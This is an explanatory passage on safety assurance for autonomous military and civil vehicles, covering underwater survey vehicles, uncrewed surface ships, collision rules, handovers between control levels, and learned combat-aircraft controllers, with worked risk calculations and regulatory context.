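Sound travels much farther under water, at about 1,500 metres per second. Suppose a vehicle moving at 3 knots (about 1.5 m/s) detects an obstacle 60 metres ahead. It will reach the obstacle in 39 seconds. If its support ship is 30 km away, the warning and the answer each take 20 seconds to arrive, so the answer comes too late even if the supervisor decides instantly. On a covert mission, the warning could also reveal where the vehicle is.

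A better link would only partly solve this. Lloyd's Register's *Trust in autonomy* (2026) points out that a submerged vehicle can't use radar or cameras and has to rely on sonar, inertial navigation and software. A distant supervisor would therefore depend on the vehicle's sensors, just as the Patriot crews depended mostly on information from Patriot.

The Royal Navy accepted early that a large underwater vehicle would have to work out of contact. The Defence and Security Accelerator's *Competition document* (2019) invited companies to convert a crewed submersible into an autonomous one that could operate alone for at least three months. It ruled out constant remote control but required tests of whether people could remotely give the vehicle a new task or abort its mission. People can do either only when the vehicle is in contact. If it calls in once a day, they learn of a fault 12 hours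 after it occurs on average, and the vehicle may have travelled 67 km in that time at 3 knots.

In a 2025 article on drones in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems*, Nick Tudor of the software verification company D-RisQ complains that most developers concentrate on what their machine can do. He says they pay less attention to showing that it won't do anything unwanted and to describing what happens when something goes wrong. Tudor treats the loss of a drone's link as a failure that will happen sooner or later, but a submerged vehicle normally has no link.

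The safety argument therefore can't include the tenfold credit for a supervisor, and long trials can't make up the difference. The 2019 competition allowed for up to two years at sea, which is enough for eight three-month missions. Eight missions without a dangerous failure would show with 95% confidence only that the probability of one in any given mission is below 31%. Most of the evidence has to come from analysis, simulation and shorter tests.

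### Safety inside the defined context

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to organise that evidence. Version 1.1 appeared this July, so King and Nair must have used an earlier one. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. SACE divides this into two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. It assumes that somebody else has defined "sufficiently safe", covers only work done before the system enters service, and does not deal with groups of vehicles working together.

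In an illustrative survey, a 12-metre vehicle follows a preset 60-kilometre route along a seabed cable, 40 metres down, and surfaces at a pick-up point. As with the rockets, the engineers would have to produce a safety argument about harm to people, such as the crew of a boat that the vehicle might hit or drag under.

The engineers first define the operating context, which consists of what the vehicle may do by itself, the scenarios it may meet, and the operating domain (the "operational domain model" in SACE). In this survey, the domain includes charted wrecks, currents of up to half a knot and boats at the surface. It excludes fishing gear because the authorities have closed the area to fishing.

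The operating domain needs to be described in enough detail to show what the sensors might miss. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain includes "walls". That word covers both plaster and glass, but some sensors can't detect glass. "Boats" is too broad in the same way, because a vehicle that listens for engines will not hear a boat drifting with its engine off.

Next, the engineers look for decisions that could hurt somebody. At each decision point, they compare the real situation with what the software has registered and work out where each option leads. For the decision to surface, part of the analysis might look like this:

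| Boat overhead? | Does the software register one? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wait below | Safe while the battery lasts |
| Yes | Yes | Rise | Collision |
| Yes | No | Rise | Collision |
| No | Yes | Wait below | Needless delay, and a risk of losing power |
| No | No | Rise | Safe |

Under SACE, both collisions are the same hazardous scenario, in which the vehicle rises from its pick-up point while a boat is overhead. The software's register of events is only a possible cause of that scenario. The table also shows that waiting has its own risk, because a vehicle that runs out of power may surface uncontrolled.

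The safe operating concept then sets out how the whole vehicle must behave to prevent such scenarios. It might require the vehicle to stay at least 20 metres deep when a boat is within 250 metres. Rising the last 20 metres at 0.5 m/s takes 40 seconds, in which a boat at 10 knots covers 206 metres. A boat at 20 knots covers 412 metres, so the engineers would have to increase the distance or justify assuming that boats will be slower. The concept can also define a reduced operating domain after a fault. If the upward-looking sonar fails, for example, the vehicle might surface only where a support ship is keeping the water clear.

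Each component must meet part of the requirement. The sonar must detect a small boat with its engine off at 250 metres, the software must respond in time, and the ballast system must hold the vehicle below 20 metres. The engineers have to explain why meeting these requirements together satisfies the original one, because a record linking them shows only that someone thought they were related.

SACE requires engineers to consider fault tolerance, runtime monitors and robustness to unforeseen circumstances when designing the system. Hawkins and colleagues say that a runtime monitor should be independent of the components it checks but may take the same inputs. A monitor that shared inputs would be a weak safeguard here, because if the sonar missed a drifting boat, both the monitor and the software that decides whether to rise would receive the same wrong data.

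Engineers must also look for dangerous failures that the design itself introduces. One technique applies prompts such as "less" and "part of" to each component to suggest how its output could be wrong. SACE adds "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. A depth reading of 25 metres when the true depth is 15 would be erroneous but credible. The vehicle could then be shallow enough for a large ship's keel to hit it while appearing to obey its 20-metre rule.

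### Safety outside it

A system can leave its context because a human operator planned to take control or because something unexpected happened. A support crew may control the vehicle at launch and recovery, but once it has submerged, any departure is unplanned and nobody can take over. SACE requires engineers to assess how the system might operate outside its domain, and to show that it will recognise the boundary and cross it safely in both directions. They must also define a minimum risk strategy for the time the system spends outside, and show that the system achieves it.

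This is harder than arguing for safety inside the context, where engineers can describe the conditions, look for missing scenarios and test the vehicle against them. Outside the context, they have no list of conditions to work from. The vehicle has to recognise unfamiliar conditions with sensors tested mostly in familiar ones, and then do something safe in a situation that nobody has analysed.

The claim is easier to support in one respect, because the vehicle no longer has to finish its task. If one simple action were safe almost everywhere, the engineers wouldn't need to know exactly what had gone wrong. For rockets, self-destruction over an empty sea is close to such an action. An underwater vehicle has no equivalent, as the survey will show.

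Some boundaries are easier to recognise than others. A vehicle can measure its depth and remaining charge, but it can't directly measure the error in its position, because if it knew the error it could correct it. Recognising a kind of object that the engineers excluded is harder still.

The chance of a dangerous outcome outside the context depends on four quantities:

danger per mission = q × [m × u + (1 − m) × s]

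Here q is the chance that the vehicle leaves the context on a mission, m is the chance that it doesn't recognise that it has left, u is the chance of a dangerous outcome if it carries on unaware, and s is the chance of a dangerous outcome if it uses its fallback. Suppose the vehicle leaves its context on 1 mission in 50 and fails to recognise this 1 time in 5. Carrying on leads to a dangerous outcome 1 time in 10, and using the fallback does so 1 time in 200. The chance of a dangerous outcome after leaving the context is then 0.02 × (0.02 + 0.004) = 0.00048 per mission, or nearly 5 in 10,000. This exceeds a safety target of 1 in 10,000, even without counting dangers inside the context.

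A perfect fallback would reduce the danger only to 4 in 10,000, because most of it comes from failures to recognise the boundary. Reducing those failures from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50 would cut the danger to about 1.4 in 10,000. To demonstrate that improvement with 95% confidence, testers would have to stage 149 departures from the context, and the vehicle would have to recognise every one. The result would apply only to the kinds of departure they had thought to stage.

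### A survey that meets an uncharted net

Suppose the vehicle is 40 km along its route when it approaches an illegally set fishing net. The engineers excluded fishing gear from its operating context, so the net puts the vehicle outside that context. Excluding a hazard simplifies the vehicle's task and means the engineers don't need evidence that it can find its way round the hazard, but the vehicle must still detect it.

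The mesh reflects little sound, but the forward sonar detects a line of floats 60 metres ahead. A simple rule might treat any wide, uncharted object near the route as a sign that the vehicle has left its context. If the vehicle passes five shoals of fish on each survey and 1 in 10 triggers the rule, about 4 surveys in 10 will include at least one needless fallback. A stricter rule would interrupt fewer surveys but miss more nets.

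If the software misses the floats, the first sign that the vehicle is caught in a net may be that it slows down while its motor draws more power. Stopping the propeller is probably the best first response, because more thrust could tighten the mesh or drag a small boat attached to the net. Dropping ballast might not free the vehicle and could pull the net upwards.

If the software recognises the floats in time, the vehicle can stop, surface or return. Each choice creates a new hazard.

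Unlike a robot on a floor, a vehicle that stops in mid-water keeps drifting, and its fins have little effect without water flowing over them. If it takes 5 seconds to respond and another 20 metres to stop, it ends up about 32 metres from the net, and a half-knot current towards the net would carry it there in about two minutes. It could settle on the seabed instead, but a trawler's gear might catch it, and it would use up its battery while nobody knew where it was.

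Surfacing restores radio contact, so a person can help again. Rising 40 metres at 0.5 m/s takes 80 seconds, during which the same current would carry the vehicle to about 12 metres from the net, which is the vehicle's own length. In a current of 0.8 knots, it would reach the net before it reached the surface. It would also surface where a fishing boat is more likely than usual, because someone has to tend the net. On the surface, it is an obstacle to other vessels and is subject to the collision rules that apply to uncrewed ships.

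Returning keeps the vehicle away from boats, and it has already found the route clear. But if it left with enough charge for 66 km, it has only 26 km left and can't get back to the start. With a navigation error of 0.5% of the distance travelled, it could also be 200 metres from its estimated position, so it could hit a wreck 150 metres to one side of the return route.

The best choice therefore changes along the route. The people who plan the survey can set it for each stretch before launch:

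| Stretch of route | Conditions | Preset fallback | Main new hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 km | Shipping lane overhead | Back away and return to the start | A second net across the way back |
| 20 to 50 km | Open sea with few boats | Back away and surface | A silent boat overhead |
| 50 to 60 km | Support ship within range of sound signals | Back away, settle on the seabed and signal | A trawler's gear |

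Human judgement is useful even without a link to the vehicle. Before the mission, planners can examine all three rows of the table without time pressure, consult people who fish in the area and cancel the survey if no fallback is good enough for some stretch. Afterwards, they can review why the vehicle used a fallback and correct the table. But they can plan fallbacks only for hazards they foresee, and those plans work only if the vehicle knows which stretch it is in.

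The table also needs rules for combinations of faults. If the vehicle meets a net beneath the shipping lane and its battery fails, it can neither return nor safely surface. Three faults, alone or together, give seven combinations for each stretch and 21 for the whole route, few enough for planners to review them all. Ten faults would give 1,023 combinations per stretch, and planners would have to rely on a general order of priorities without having checked its result for each combination.

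### What proofs for smaller vehicles cover

Engineers can mathematically prove that software follows rules of this kind. *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) gives such a proof for part of the assurance case of an underwater vehicle 46 cm long. Isabelle is a program that checks proofs, and SACM is a standard format for assurance cases.

D-RisQ was developing a runtime monitor called the Last Response Engine. It sits between the autopilot and an "operator", which can be a person or the navigation software. The monitor has four modes, and in normal operation it sets a speed of 1 m/s. Near an obstacle, it reduces the speed to 0.1 m/s. If it detects that an obstacle is on an unsafe course, it steers the vehicle away. In the fourth mode, it only passes the operator's commands to the autopilot.

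The team wrote the rules for changing between modes as a mathematical model. They used theorem proving, which can establish a result for all values at once, because distance and speed can take infinitely many values and a program couldn't check every state in turn. They linked each requirement to the part of the model that fulfils it and used the model to show that the monitor's design meets the requirements. One requirement is that the monitor never reaches a deadlock, a state in which it can do nothing further. Isabelle, the theorem prover, also tracked physical units, so nobody could mistakenly compare a speed with a distance.

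This is much stronger evidence about the mode-changing rules than any practical number of trials. It does not show that the sonar will detect an obstacle or measure its distance correctly, because the model takes detection and distance as inputs. If the sonar fails to detect the net, the vehicle can hit it even though the monitor follows every rule.

Foster and colleagues also limited the case to maintenance work in an enclosed pond. Before the monitor takes control, the vehicle must be more than 7.5 metres from any moving obstacle. That distance is ample for a small vehicle in a pond but far too short for a large one that needs 20 metres to stop.

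Some of the monitor's rules would need rethinking for a vehicle that works out of contact. The monitor starts in the mode that passes on the operator's commands, and it takes control only when the operator requests it. If a large vehicle restarted 40 metres down after a power failure, an operator on shore could not make that request. If the operator was the navigation software, the monitor would provide no protection until that software sent the request. A proof that the monitor follows these rules would still be correct in both cases.

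In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue that proving something about a model is never enough, because engineers must also link the model to the real system. They propose an assurance case that software re-evaluates during operation, using data from the system, and apply the approach to an underwater vehicle. For the illustrative survey, the case might assume that the position error stays below 300 metres. An error of 0.5% of the distance travelled would reach that limit only at the end of the route. If a faulty sensor doubled the error, it would reach the limit after 30 km, and the software could mark the claim as no longer supported.

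An engineer might stop a land system in response to that result, but nobody would receive it from a vehicle under water, so it would have to trigger a preset fallback. The program that re-evaluates the safety case would then be part of the vehicle's safety equipment and would itself need assurance. The program could detect the problem only if the faulty sensor's readings conflicted with another source of information.

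Proofs and calculations like these are one kind of evidence for verification, the final stage of SACE and the one that version 1.1 revised most. Engineers have to show that the evidence for each requirement is appropriate and trustworthy. For the survey vehicle, a proof would be appropriate for the rule that selects a fallback, but the claim that the sonar can detect nets needs trials with real nets, in different currents and at different angles.

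Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships, is separately assessing Herne against its own code for uncrewed vessels and its detailed rules for building submersibles. In April 2026, it expected Herne to become the first extra-large underwater vehicle certified to that code, but it was still assessing the vehicle's control software. Both companies have a commercial interest in describing this as a breakthrough.

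BAE has also redesigned the vehicle since the 2024 trials. Dee reports in *BAE plans trials of updated Herne XLAUV* that the new version has a different frame and was due to enter the water in 2026, with trials in Canada in 2027. BAE will have to show which earlier results still apply. If the new version turns more slowly or carries a different sonar, its engineers can't simply reuse the evidence that the old one avoided nets.

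## Uncrewed ships that must avoid collisions

Unlike a submerged vehicle, a ship on the surface can usually reach its operators by radio, but it has to share the water with ferries, yachts, fishing boats and other ships. Its owner can set the route, speed and destination before it sails but can't know what the other vessels will do, so the mission is only partly known in advance, even on a route the ship sails every day.

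### A known route through unknown traffic

Navigators judge an encounter by the closest point of approach, which is how near two vessels will come if both keep their course and speed. If r is the other vessel's position relative to one's own, and v is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes after

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance between them is then |r + vt|. (To find r · v, multiply the east-west parts of r and v together, do the same with the north-south parts, and add the results.)

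Suppose an uncrewed vessel is heading north at 5 m/s, about 10 knots. A small cargo ship 3,000 metres to the east and 2,400 metres to the north is heading west at the same speed. The uncrewed vessel will cross ahead of the ship after eight minutes, and a minute later they will be at their closest, 424 metres apart. If the ship speeds up by 1 m/s, the closest distance shrinks to 77 metres. The route's planners could not have known either distance.

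Unlike waves and currents, other crews react to what the uncrewed vessel does. If a software update makes the vessel turn earlier, the crews it meets will respond differently, so encounters recorded before the update become weaker evidence about those after it. Crews may also react to how the vessel looks. A skipper who notices a low grey boat with nobody aboard might keep well clear of it or come closer to see it. The Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) includes "physical appearance to other mariners" among the details that help determine a vessel's risk category.

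A distress call can end the planned mission. According to the guide, an uncrewed vessel does not breach the duty to help if it cannot take people aboard. But its remote controllers must alert the authorities once they know of people in distress, and may have to keep the vessel in place to relay communications for the rescuers.

### Rules that call for seamanship

The international collision regulations (COLREGs) set out how vessels must avoid each other. Engineers can turn some of these rules into software fairly directly. When two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead of the other. In the example, the uncrewed vessel must therefore give way, probably by turning right to pass behind the cargo ship.

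The cargo ship must at first keep its course and speed. It may act once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not giving way, and must act once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself. If the uncrewed vessel were in the cargo ship's place, its software would need a numerical threshold for when this is "apparent". Suppose it waits until 90 seconds before the predicted collision. If 1 crew in 20 gives way later than that, both vessels will start to manoeuvre in 1 encounter in 20, and they may turn towards each other. Acting at 180 seconds would leave more room, but both vessels would manoeuvre in more encounters, because more crews would still be about to give way.

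Rule 2 is harder still because engineers have no list of the precautions it requires. Following the other rules does not excuse anyone for neglecting a precaution required by the "ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. For example, an experienced officer who sees a cluster of dinghies turning unpredictably will guess that they are racing and go round the whole fleet, even if none of them is on a collision course. Rule 2 also allows a vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

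The regulations are written for human readers. Rajabally and Wylie, engineers at the consultancy BMT, point out in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea* that applying them to an autonomous vessel requires some interpretation, and that the usual test is then whether the vessel is as safe as one with a human in charge. They consider this test less demanding than reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, but potentially harder to support with evidence.

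The naval guide requires an uncrewed boat to compare well with a crewed one on safety, and requires its owner to reduce the risk further where the cost is reasonable. Suppose crewed boats have 10 serious collisions in 100,000 voyages and an uncrewed one would have 9. The uncrewed boat passes the comparison, but if a cheap second radar would cut the figure to 4, the owner still has to fit it.

Supporters of autonomy often point to human error. Rajabally and Wylie cite European figures for 2014 to 2021 in which human action made up 68.3% of the factors contributing to accidents at sea. Such figures leave out the accidents that people prevented. For example, crews might prevent a collision in 9,990 of every 10,000 dangerous encounters and cause 7 of the 10 collisions that still happen. Software that never made the crews' mistakes but prevented a collision in only 9,980 encounters would double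 the number of collisions to 20. In the doctoral thesis *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, Twomey (2025) accepts that an uncrewed ship puts no crew of its own at risk, but considers the wider claim that autonomy improves safety unverified.

### Six levels of control

The Defence Maritime Regulator, which oversees all British defence activity at sea, uses six levels of control that it took from a British industry code of practice:

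| Level | Who controls the vessel |
|---|---|
| 0: crewed | People aboard |
| 1: operated | A remote operator makes every decision |
| 2: directed | The vessel may suggest actions, but acts only with the operator's permission |
| 3: delegated | The vessel announces what it intends to do and acts unless the operator objects in time |
| 4: monitored | The vessel decides, acts and reports, and an operator may watch |
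| 5: autonomous | The vessel decides and acts without having to tell anyone |

The human is in the loop at levels 1 and 2 and on the loop at levels 3 and 4. If the operator falls asleep at level 2, the vessel doesn't make the turn it has suggested, and failing to turn could cause a collision. If the operator falls asleep at level 3, the vessel makes the turn even if it is a bad one.

The regulator expects more evidence at higher levels and at greater range. The expectation about range makes sense because an operator who can see the boat can check its sensor readings.

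The guide defines an autonomous system as one whose course of action may be unpredictable, but owners are also expected to show that their vessels behave in "a predictable manner that is safe". An owner can partly reconcile the two by arguing that the vessel's behaviour stays within set limits. For example, the software might always keep the vessel at least 500 metres from any ship it detects, although nobody can say beforehand which way it will turn. That may satisfy a safety engineer, but the crew of the other ship needs to know which way the vessel will turn.

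### Changing level during a voyage

*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) says that most autonomous vessels will probably operate at several levels of autonomy, even within a single voyage. Each level needs different safety evidence. Safety under remote control depends on the delay in the radio link and the operator's skill. When the operator can veto the ship's decisions, it depends on whether they can object in time, and under full autonomy it depends on the software. A safety argument for one level therefore can't support another, and separate arguments for each level don't cover the change between them.

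In an invented voyage, handovers contribute half of the risk:

| Part of the voyage | Level | Hours | Chance of dangerous failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving harbour | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 per hour | 0.00001 |
| Coastal waters | 3 | 4 | 1 in 100,000 per hour | 0.00004 |
| Open sea | 5 | 20 | 1 in 400,000 per hour | 0.00005 |
| Two handovers | | | 1 in 20,000 each | 0.0001 |
| Whole voyage | | 25 | | 0.0002 |

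If the owner's limit were 0.00015, the three levels would pass easily by themselves but the voyage would fail.

A handover to an operator during an encounter can fail because too little time remains. Suppose the vessel detects a problem 90 seconds before a predicted collision and alerts an operator. The operator needs 40 seconds to understand the situation and the vessel needs 60 seconds to turn clear, so the turn starts 10 seconds too late. The vessel has to alert the operator earlier or keep control until the encounter is over.

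The vessel and its operator also have to agree on who is in control. One safe arrangement is for the vessel to request a handover and keep avoiding traffic until it receives the operator's acceptance. If that message is lost, the operator may send steering commands that the vessel ignores, but the vessel still avoids other ships. If it gave up control as soon as it sent the request, nobody would be steering. When the link fails completely, the vessel needs a preset response with its own safety argument, as a remotely piloted aircraft does.

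A vessel that uses three levels has six possible handovers, because it can move between any two levels in either direction. A vessel that uses all five uncrewed levels has 20. Designers can forbid some handovers and plan others for fixed places, such as a harbour mouth, where crews can rehearse. Unplanned handovers are more dangerous because they usually begin when something has already gone wrong.

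The operator must also be free to take over. If each vessel needs attention for 6 minutes in every hour, at unrelated times, an operator with two vessels will have both needing attention at once 1% of the time. With ten vessels, at least two will need attention at once 26% of the time. A storm would raise both figures because it would affect every vessel in the area. Twomey tests his method on the case of a fire in a control centre on land, which could leave several ships without supervisors at once.

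Rajabally and Wylie describe a tool, commissioned by the European Maritime Safety Agency, that helps show what changes at a handover. The analyst divides the mission into control actions and records whether a person or a machine performs each one, who supervises it, and whether they are aboard. Comparing the records for two levels shows which duties pass to a different person or machine. The tool rates each danger by how severe the outcome could be and how well independent safeguards would prevent it. It doesn't need an estimate of likelihood, which is useful when nobody knows how often the software fails, but its ratings can't be added up like the figures in the table.

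### From a hazard to a safety target

Barker and colleagues work for Safeguard Engineering, a British consultancy, and Groom formerly ran the Defence Maritime Regulator. They want to replace some of the arguments that developers now write separately for each vessel with a method based on IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software. They propose using the results as evidence for the parts of a safety case that concern AI, not as a substitute for the safety case.

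Under IEC 61508, engineers identify hazards, assess their risk and give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A higher level requires stronger evidence. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows between 1 and 10 dangerous failures in a million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

The paper does not calculate a level for its example vessel, but an invented case shows how engineers might. Suppose the owner will accept no more than 5 fatal collisions in 100 million hours, and that 1 in 10 dangerous failures of the collision-avoidance function kills somebody. The function can then be allowed no more than 5 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, which puts it at level 2. If a remote operator catches 9 in 10 of these failures, the limit rises to 5 in a million hours and the function needs only level 1.

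The operator's contribution needs its own evidence, as the Patriot accidents showed. Without an operator, the figure is 5 dangerous failures in ten million hours, which sea trials cannot realistically demonstrate. A trial would have to run without failure for about 6 million hours, or 680 years of continuous sailing, to support that figure with 95% confidence. IEC 61508 therefore relies heavily on how engineers specify, build and check the function. Its methods suit software whose behaviour engineers can specify completely, which they cannot do for a neural network that recognises boats.

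Barker and colleagues keep the standard's methods for finding hazards and setting targets. For building and checking the AI, they add IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024. It sorts AI in two ways. A usage level describes how the AI affects safety:

- At level A1, the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically.
- At level A2, it is part of such a system but cannot make the decision automatically. Barker and colleagues use this level for decisions that a human authorises.
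- At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.

An AI that turns the rudder itself is at usage level A1, while one that only recommends a turn for an operator to approve is at A2. Moving from A2 to A1 raises the safety target, as it did in the invented calculation. Other usage levels cover AI that engineers use only during development and AI that cannot affect safety.

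A technology class describes whether engineers know how to assure the AI. Existing standards are enough for Class 1 systems, such as a fixed set of rules written by experts. Class 2 systems, which often include learned perception with safeguards such as redundancy, need additional methods. For Class 3 systems, such as an opaque controller that keeps learning at sea, no known method reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

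### Evidence for a learned lookout

The paper's example is a vessel at level 5 that uses a deep neural network to recognise objects in camera images. The network does not learn during operation, and the vessel also has other inputs, such as radar. Barker and colleagues therefore place it at A1 and in Class 2. If the network kept learning at sea, they would no longer have a reason to treat it as Class 2.

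Adding radar to cameras helps only if the two fail at different times. Suppose that in calm seas the cameras miss 1 small boat in 200 and the radar misses 1 in 100. In rough seas, where spray covers the lenses and waves clutter the radar picture, the cameras miss 1 in 10 and the radar misses 1 in 5. If a tenth of encounters happen in rough seas, multiplying the two sensors' average miss rates gives a 1 in 2,400 chance that both miss a boat. The actual rate is about 1 in 490, because rough seas make both sensors worse at the same time.

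The technical report divides the AI's work into acquiring data, learning from it, and processing new inputs to produce an output. At each stage, developers have to state which properties they want, how they will achieve and check them, and what result is good enough. Barker and colleagues work through one property, "specifiability", at the learning stage. They require the network to correctly identify varied objects and unpredictable behaviour in different weather and sea states.

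Developers would have to specify how much data they need and what it must cover, including kinds of object, weather, places and backgrounds. They could create examples by hand or use active learning, in which the model helps select examples for people to label next. They would trace the data to the requirements and test the network's robustness. They would also write rules for labelling, set a minimum number of annotators, and have independent reviewers check a random sample of labels.

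The paper calls these considerations quantitative but doesn't say how many images or annotators are enough, or how many wrong labels the developers may accept. Some of these numbers are easy to supply. For example, a reviewer who checks 299 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes can claim with 95% confidence that no more than 1 label in 100 is wrong.

Coverage is much harder. Twelve kinds of vessel, 5 sea states, 4 kinds of light and 3 levels of visibility make 720 combinations. A test set of 100,000 images, spread evenly, would provide about 139 for each. Recognising the vessel in all 139 would support a claim that the system misses the vessel in no more than about 1 in 47 images of that combination. The camera will take many pictures of each boat it meets, but glare that hides the boat in one picture will often hide it in the next.

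The example also stops before the software plans a path, which is when it must comply with the collision regulations. Even if a network identified every dinghy in the race, the software could still plan a path through the middle of them. Barker and colleagues don't show what evidence would establish that a planner follows the ordinary practice of seamen.

They acknowledge several other gaps. Class 3 AI still needs its own assurance methods, and until these exist, they advise against relying on it alone for safety. Designers can restrict where it learns, have simpler software check its decisions, or make it fall back to a lower level of control. The fallback works only if the vessel is in contact with an operator who is ready. They also want to connect their method with systems-theoretic process analysis, which is used to find dangerous interactions between parts, even when each part works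 correctly. They think this analysis identifies hazards well but often doesn't turn them into requirements that engineers can verify for AI. They say their own method "is not a light touch", so developers and regulators need practical guidance.

One recommended strategy for vessels entering service is "crawl, walk, run". A vessel starts at a low level of autonomous control, in narrow conditions and with strong outside safeguards. The owner raises the level, widens the conditions and relaxes the safeguards as evidence accumulates. This is sensible, but evidence from one level only partly supports moving to the next. Suppose that at level 2 the software suggests 10,000 manoeuvres and the operator rejects 40 bad ones. If the operator catches 9 in 10 bad suggestions, the software made about 44. The record does not show what would have happened if the operator had accepted the 40, including whether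 the software would have recovered in time. Simulation can fill some of this gap if the simulated crews react as real ones would.

### Two accidents in American trials

In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and reported the collision that August. The two boats came from rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that the moving boat approached at high speed while the other was adrift.

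A few weeks earlier, in another Navy test, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because it comes from only one source and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

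If this account is right, testing each company's product separately might not have prevented the accidents. If the external software stopped sending commands, for example, the boat's controller could stop the boat or continue with the last command it received. Either response might pass the boatbuilder's tests but differ from what the software supplier expected. With three kinds of boat and three software suppliers, engineers would have nine pairings to test, and they would have to retest three whenever one supplier updated its product.

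The collision also shows a weakness of stopping as a fallback state. A stationary boat no longer runs into anyone, but it relies on everyone else to see and avoid it. A boat travelling at 30 knots that detects it 200 metres ahead has 13 seconds to turn. If the boats in a trial track each other through position reports, the fault that stalls one boat might also stop its reports. The organisers could guard against this by halting every boat nearby until they had recovered the stalled one.

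The towing accident endangered a person even though the vessel was not navigating. A safety argument that considered only collision avoidance could easily omit towing. The safety case should treat towing as another mode with its own handover. During towing, the software must be unable to start the engine, preferably because of a physical switch that the crew of the towing boat can check.

According to two of Reuters' sources, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied autonomous software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy office that buys uncrewed vessels also came under review after a series of setbacks. Reuters does not report that investigators blamed L3Harris for either accident.

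### Rules for merchant ships and for the Navy

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July as voluntary guidance for cargo ships. It aims for the safety expected of a conventional ship and gives autonomous ships no privileges over other traffic. The master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

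The code asks the owner to define an operational envelope, which sets out what the ship can do and within what limits, including different limits for different modes in one voyage. If one system fails but the ship can still work within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state. If it can't, it must enter a predefined fallback state that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment. A ship outside its envelope that has not entered a fallback state is in an unsafe state. A boat that stalls unexpectedly among fast traffic is probably in an unsafe state. Stopping would count as a fallback state only if the boat's designers had planned for it and shown that it protects others in such traffic.

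The code also says that if a control centre has approval to operate one ship, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind that approval before the centre takes on a second.

IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version of its voluntary code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Before then, governments are supposed to collect experience with the voluntary code. The committee ran out of time to draft a plan for this and will return to it in December 2026. Collisions alone will be too few to compare, so the data will be useful only if owners also report near misses and handovers, and all report them in the same way.

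The code excludes warships and naval auxiliaries, so navies need their own rules. In Britain, a registration committee decides whether each uncrewed craft is a "vessel" or "equipment". The collision regulations apply to every registered vessel, which can comply by itself or with the help of people and systems elsewhere. For equipment, the regulator decides case by case. The owner of either must protect other people at sea, which matters because a passing skipper can't tell which kind a craft is.

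The classification rules are still being developed. Allison (2026), in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*, reported in September that an opposition MP had asked what had changed since July. Defence minister Luke Pollard replied that work with the regulator was continuing and that all the Royal Navy's autonomous systems operate under the existing Defence Maritime Regulations. His reported answer gave no date for completing the work.

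The Society of Maritime Industries, a British trade association, complains that the current framework consists of prescriptive rules for crewed vessels and limits what the country can do with autonomous ones. Barker and colleagues describe the regulator's approach more favourably, as tailored and goal-based. The naval guide partly supports both descriptions. Owners may meet the purpose of a rule by other means, but existing law and standards are expected to cover most of the vessel, with a small set of additional requirements for decision-making systems. Those requirements would have to cover the lookout, the choice of manoeuvre and every handover.

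## Combat aircraft flown by learned software

Barker and colleagues suggest using simpler software to check the decisions of learned software at sea. The US Air Force has relied on such checks in the air since December 2022, when controllers that had learned to dogfight in simulation first flew a real fighter. Nobody could verify the controllers, so the safety argument rested on limits placed on them and on pilots aboard who could switch them off. The fighters that the Air Force ordered in June 2026 carry no pilot, so the software that checks the controllers has to provide more of the safety.

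### Learning to dogfight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme with simulated dogfights, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to reduce the risk of later flights. It started with dogfights because human pilots also have to master those basic manoeuvres before they escort other aircraft or attack air defences. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one of the entries. The entry's developers used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The controller had several policies, each specialised for part of a fight, and repeatedly selected the one that suited the situation. Its practice opponents included DARPA's own software, the other finalists' controllers and expert human pilots.

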